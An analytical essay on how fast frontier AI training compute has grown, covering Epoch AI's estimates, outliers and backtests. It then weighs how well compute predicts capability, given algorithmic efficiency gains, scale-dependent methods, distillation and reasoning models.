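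The compute of frontier models, the ten largest at any time, does show a break. It grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a trend that slows around 2018 fits better than a straight line in every resample. The BIC difference between the two fits is 38 with the two largest AlphaGo systems and 21 without them. Without them, fitting a change of slope gives growth by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, and fitting a line with a jump gives 4.8. The BIC scores of these last two fits differ by less than 2, which is insignificant by Lohn's convention. Epoch AI suggests that developers could scale up quickly at first because early experiments were small relative to the available hardware, and that this ended when runs above roughly 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. It says it isn't confident in this explanation.

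The definition of the frontier matters more than the choice between these shapes. On the same data, the 2022 rule for large-scale models gives growth of 3.7 times a year (interval 3.4 to 4.0), while the top-ten rule gives 5.3 (interval 4.9 to 5.7). Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of 36. Neither interval accounts for it, because each is calculated using only one definition.

The top-ten rule may distort the trend because it was easier to satisfy when the database held few models. The 2022 dataset has only seven models from 2010 and 2011, so a modest system could rank among the largest. The rule became stricter as the database grew. If it had selected the top half of models in 2010 and the top tenth by 2024, and compute varied between models of the same date with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the tighter selection alone would multiply the measured annual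 growth factor by about 1.17, turning a true factor of 4.5 into 5.3. It could also create an apparent slowdown if most of the tightening happened early.

Epoch AI checked its selection rule by varying the number of models from 5 to 20, and growth stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. This is mildly reassuring. A longer list includes more small early models, so if sparse data had a strong effect, growth should rise steadily as the list gets longer, but it barely rises. However, every version still selects a fixed number of models from a growing database, and selecting a fixed percentage of each year's models would be a better test. In a later check on frontier models, Epoch AI found growth of about 4.2 times a year, with similar results for the top 5, 10 and 15 and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. That check avoids the sparsest years, so it supports the recent rate much better than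 the estimate of 5.3 times a year.

Epoch AI has changed its labels since 2022. It now uses "large-scale" for any model trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, and it bases its current growth estimate of 5 times a year on the top five language models. Choosing the best-performing models instead of the largest would change the result again. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have meant a 56-fold increase.

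### Outliers

Sevilla and colleagues excluded models more than two standard deviations below the average for their time, often from new areas such as poker or the card game Hanabi. By default they kept exceptionally large models, because they wanted to study models that push the limits. According to the text, they excluded five models. Even if all five dated from 2019 and lay three orders of magnitude below the trend line, restoring them would lengthen the doubling time only from 5.6 to about 5.8 months, because the sample has nearly a hundred models since 2010 and points near the middle of its date range have little effect on the slope.

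In a small sample, one model can greatly change the estimated growth rate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which projects the computation available to civilisation, fits a line through 12 frontier models and gets growth of 3.51 times a year. The paper notes that leaving out the language model BERT-Large, a low outlier, moves the rate towards the 4.2 it attributes to Sevilla and colleagues. Its projections for 2035 differ by a factor of 5 between the 3.51 and 4.2 rates.

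The most influential high outliers are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017. In the 2022 dataset, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that within the year. Because both systems came near the end of OpenAI's data, they made growth look faster there, but they fall near the start of the large-scale era, so they make its growth look slower. Readers raised this soon after the 2022 paper appeared, and one of its authors was sympathetic to treating both systems as off-trend.

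Sevilla and colleagues contradict themselves on how much the pair matters. They write that including both in the trend for record-setting models gives a doubling time of one year from 2015 to 2022, but the table beside the text gives 8.5 months with them and 7.5 without. Over five years, compute would grow 32-fold with a one-year doubling time, about 130-fold with 8.5 months and about 260-fold with 7.5 months. The table also contains an error, since its interval for the 7.5-month estimate, 6.1 to 7.1 months, excludes the estimate. The only safe conclusion is that including the two systems slows the measured trend and makes it much noisier.

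The 2024 figures are clearer. With a change of slope allowed, Epoch AI finds recent frontier growth of 3.3 times a year with the AlphaGo pair and 4.2 times without it, a difference that compounds to about threefold over five years. It prefers to exclude the pair because these game-playing programs spent most of their compute simulating games to generate training data. This reason is sensible, but it would also apply to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which Epoch AI didn't exclude. It is also weaker now, because systems that generate much of their own training data have become less unusual. According to Epoch AI, developers have rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, since late 2024.

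### Predicting later models

Another test of a trend is what it would have predicted. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and found that growth of 4 to 5 times a year would reach 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, close to its estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The test is partly circular because the data used to estimate that growth rate included GPT-4. Epoch AI therefore also calculated rates using only data up to June 2020, which gave 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. The table projects from the same starting point using these rates and those from the 2022 paper and its two predecessors.

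| Basis of the rate | Growth | Predicted for March 2023 | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyzhov, 2018 to 2020 | at most 1.4× a year | at most 8 × 10²³ | at least 25 times too low |
| 2022 paper, large-scale models | 2.3× a year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 times too low |
| Notable models to June 2020 | 3.2× a year | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 times too low |
| 2022 paper, regular-scale models | 4.3× a year | 2 × 10²⁵ | about right |
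| Frontier models to June 2020 | 6.9× a year | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 times too high |
| OpenAI, 2012 to 2018 | 11.5× a year | 3 × 10²⁶ | 15 times too high |

The two rates available in June 2020 give predictions for GPT-4 that differ ninefold, and the estimate of its training compute falls between them and is too uncertain to rule out either. The rows from the 2022 paper are harder to reconcile with its third era. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" fits a separate line to the largest models, but its line for regular-scale models would have predicted GPT-4 better.

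From GPT-3, growth of 4.3 times a year gives between 5 and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, while the large-scale rate gives only about 2 × 10²⁵. This is a good result for a rate published more than three years earlier, but it depends on starting from GPT-3. From AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP by Lyzhov's comparison, the same rate gives about thirty times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

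## Whether training compute is a good proxy for capability

Even an accurate forecast of training compute only predicts an input, while most people who use the trend want to know what future models will be able to do. The 2022 paper treats training compute as a quantifiable proxy for progress in machine learning. Epoch AI's 2024 update calls compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes it as a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do.

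The reason lies in scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training the same kind of model at many sizes. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In a widely used version of the law:

loss = L₀ + a / Nᵅ + b / Dᵝ

A model's loss, or prediction error, falls by a predictable amount as the network gets more connections (N) or trains on more tokens (D), though some error remains that no model can remove. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer who uses more of it on a bigger model and more data gets a lower loss. Lower loss usually goes with better benchmark scores. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also lists practical advantages of compute as a measure, including that outsiders can quantify and detect it and that few companies make the chips.

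### Effective compute

The scaling argument holds only while the method stays the same, and researchers keep finding methods that need fewer operations for the same result. Effective compute is an attempt to count both kinds of progress:

E = A × C

C is training compute, and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a 2026 method needs a third of the compute a 2025 method needed to reach the same performance, A has tripled.

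Suppose that raw compute grows 4.2-fold a year and that efficiency grows 3-fold, a rate chosen for illustration. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 12.6-fold a year and doubles every 3.3 months, while raw compute doubles every 5.8 months. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where raw compute supplies log(4.2) / log(12.6), or about 57%.

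After five years, raw compute has grown about 1,300-fold and effective compute about 318,000-fold. Two models released five years apart with identical training compute would differ 243-fold in effective compute but appear at the same height on Epoch AI's chart. Forecasters routinely use the formula. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies gains from better chips, higher spending and better algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

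### How fast efficiency improves

The classic estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same collections of text. In this law, a given number of parameters and amount of training data count for more each year. The paper estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means efficiency grew about 2.7 times a year.

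Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency when extrapolated from 2014 to 2023. Raw compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, if it doubled every six months as the 2022 paper found. This calculation is the basis for the common claim that about two-thirds of progress in language models came from scale, although the share is 58% on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in their data.

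The method also struggles to separate the effects of compute and efficiency because both rose together. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that developers with large datasets may also have unusually good or bad algorithms, which would distort the fit. The 2024 fit finds a much weaker effect from extra data than controlled experiments do, so it attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time. Whitfill initially estimates that this overstates the rate of progress ninefold. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine would reduce the estimate of algorithmic progress from 2.7 times a year to 1.1.

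Newer work uses broader measures of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. They used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and related the scores to compute with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much compute alone adds, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor depends heavily on which family is used to estimate k.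 It is 4 with Llama 2 alone and 20 with Llama 3.1 alone.

Experiments give a much lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplying these gains gives 44-fold, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57 times a year, or only 15-fold over the period.

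In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviews the evidence. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year once he includes post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after it has learned from its main body of text. The table shows what each rate would mean if raw compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year.

| Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Share of growth from raw compute |
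|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale experiments, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× | 1.49 to 1.65× (one standard deviation) | 76% |
| 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 1.8 to 6.3× (95% interval) | 59% |
| Capability scores and Llama families | 6× | 1 to 50× (across families) | 44% |
| Ho's overall guess in 2026 | 10× | 2 to 50× (80% interval) | 38% |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even higher estimate, based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. A LessWrong commenter objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people believe used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can easily match an inefficient model with less compute. I would not use 60× per year as the rate for the frontier, though it may fairly describe how quickly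 others can match an inefficient leader.

Agreement between estimates can mislead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools the 2024 rate with one derived from the falling price of using models, partly because the two are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such figures measure different things, and attributes most of the fall in price to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. That criticism seems right to me, because we can learn little from a cheaper copy of an existing model about how much compute a developer needs to build the next leading one.

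### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying A by C assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing later improvements one at a time from a small Transformer. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Adding published estimates for untested changes brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

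They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million connections. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage thus grew with scale, and the researchers extrapolated it to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
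- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data
- 2.6-fold from everything else

The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two items depend on scale and make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms.

By contrast, Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's advantage at only 6.6-fold for a run of 10²² FLOP, because their main model lets the advantage vary little with scale. Models they tried with other forms of scaling, including exponents that change over time, fitted the historical data almost as well, so the data could not show which form was right.

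The experiments do not settle the question either. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning. Their main conclusion is more robust than the 352-fold figure, since the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the difference in scaling exponents is 25% larger or smaller.

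If they are right, the growth rate of A depends on the baseline. For a series of recent Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a constant twofold advantage when measured against standard Transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example in which effective compute is E = min(A, C) × C, where C is compute and A is an algorithm's potential. That potential only helps as far as there is compute to exploit it. While A is larger than C, effective compute equals C², so if compute grows 4.2 times a year, effective compute grows 17.6 times a year without any new ideas. An analyst who divided E by C would still report that algorithms had become 4.2 times more efficient each year.

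This partly supports and partly weakens raw compute as a proxy. Compute matters more than its 57% share in the worked example suggests, because some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from scaling. But raw compute also understates how much a given increase improves capability. Gundlach and colleagues converted compute into years using Epoch AI's trend of 4.1 times a year, so their 63% figure implies that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows roughly as compute to the power 0.35. Increasing a Transformer's compute 10-fold would then be equivalent to increasing an LSTM's about 22-fold. The 63% would fall to about 37% if compute growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, and to zero if compute stopped growing.

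A forecast of zero is probably too pessimistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because compute was growing. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the scale they have.

How much scale-dependent algorithms distort a measured rate of progress depends on which older methods are used as the baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether automated research could rapidly improve AI without more hardware. He guesses that AI companies compare their new methods with those from a few months or a year earlier. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the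 new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tested its 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match them, which would make the new methods 2.5 times as efficient.

Davidson concludes that the distortion is small over such short periods. This is plausible for a company with its own scaling curves, but it does not extend to public estimates that span a decade. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute of notable models grew by several orders of magnitude, so far more of the gains attributed to new ideas could depend on scale.

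### Models that did more with less compute

GPT-5 is the clearest case of capability and training compute moving in opposite directions. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about a year's progress at the frontier. With their average k, closing that gap through compute alone would have taken about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute.

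The explanation is post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the initial learning from text, as on post-training. They then used new reinforcement learning techniques to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes a 2025 analysis as saying that reasoning models are as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

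Compute is a better proxy for GPT-5's capability if it includes experiments as well as the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute by this measure to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore gives good reason not to rank models by the compute used in their final training runs, but little reason to think compute has stopped mattering.

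Broad scores also hide differences between tasks. GPT-4.5 scores slightly above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet) on the combined scale, 2.09 against 1.97. But in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than this smaller Anthropic model.

Distillation also weakens the proxy. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which served as its teacher. The same omission occurs when a large model writes training data for a smaller one. In both cases, the smaller model looks more efficient than it would be if a developer had to start from nothing.

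Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses when it answers a question. A reasoning model can often do better on a hard problem by producing a longer chain of intermediate steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such methods improve capabilities after training has finished. One model can therefore have several benchmark scores but only one value for training compute. Part of GPT-5's lead comes from this additional reasoning, since its score was measured at a setting that lets it reason for longer.

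Capability growth also seems to have sped up without a matching acceleration in training compute. Ho and colleagues found that the growth rate of frontier capability nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This alone is weak evidence, because their test also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, likewise report faster growth since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on the current index, above even the faster trend. Meanwhile, most leading models between GPT-4 and late 2025 fell well short of the 5-fold annual trend in training compute.

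### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would produce the model's score. It then combines the result with any other evidence about the developer's resources.

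Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores can give a reasonable rough figure, but it assumes the relationship that a study of compute and capability is supposed to test. Suppose a company's methods are six times as efficient as those of the reference models, and it trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate based on its scores would be 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An analyst who plotted that estimate against the same scores would see the model fall on the curve, and would find a strong link between compute and capability and no gain in efficiency.

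The error can also distort the growth rate. If efficiency tripled each year and the reference models stayed the same, estimates made two years later would be nine times too high. The estimated compute trend would then be a trend in effective compute. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by using reference models of similar efficiency. For leading language models of 2024, it chose models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

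Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude these estimates from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field that identifies them. The advice applies to calculations such as MIRI's, which combine Epoch AI's compute figures with benchmark scores. Excluding the estimates makes the sample smaller and biases it towards developers that disclose more, but including them would be worse.

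### Where compute predicts well

The original scaling result still holds despite these objections. Within a Llama family, where the data and methods stay fixed, larger training runs produce higher capability scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that, across developers, the best performance post-training has achieved from a given amount of pre-training compute rises consistently with that compute. Among models without post-training, however, one with more compute often scores lower than one with less.

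*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) makes a stronger case for compute, attributing most of the advance at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithmic improvements shared across the industry. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 81% of those two factors combined. But it also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. When two models from the same period come from different companies, a threefold difference in training compute is weak evidence that the one trained with more compute is more capable.

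Efficiency estimates can also undervalue compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they prevented failures that appear only at scale. A method that lets a developer use ten times more compute without the run failing may save almost no compute in a small experiment.

A trend in training compute can be accurate and useful without measuring capability. Bachler et al. point out that compute depends on chip factories, power plants and grid connections that take years to build, while better methods don't have these physical limits. Electricity planners need to know how fast compute is growing, whether or not models improve at the same pace. Forecasting capability also requires an estimate of how fast efficiency improves, and raising that estimate from 3x to 10x a year increases effective compute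 after five years by a factor of about 400.
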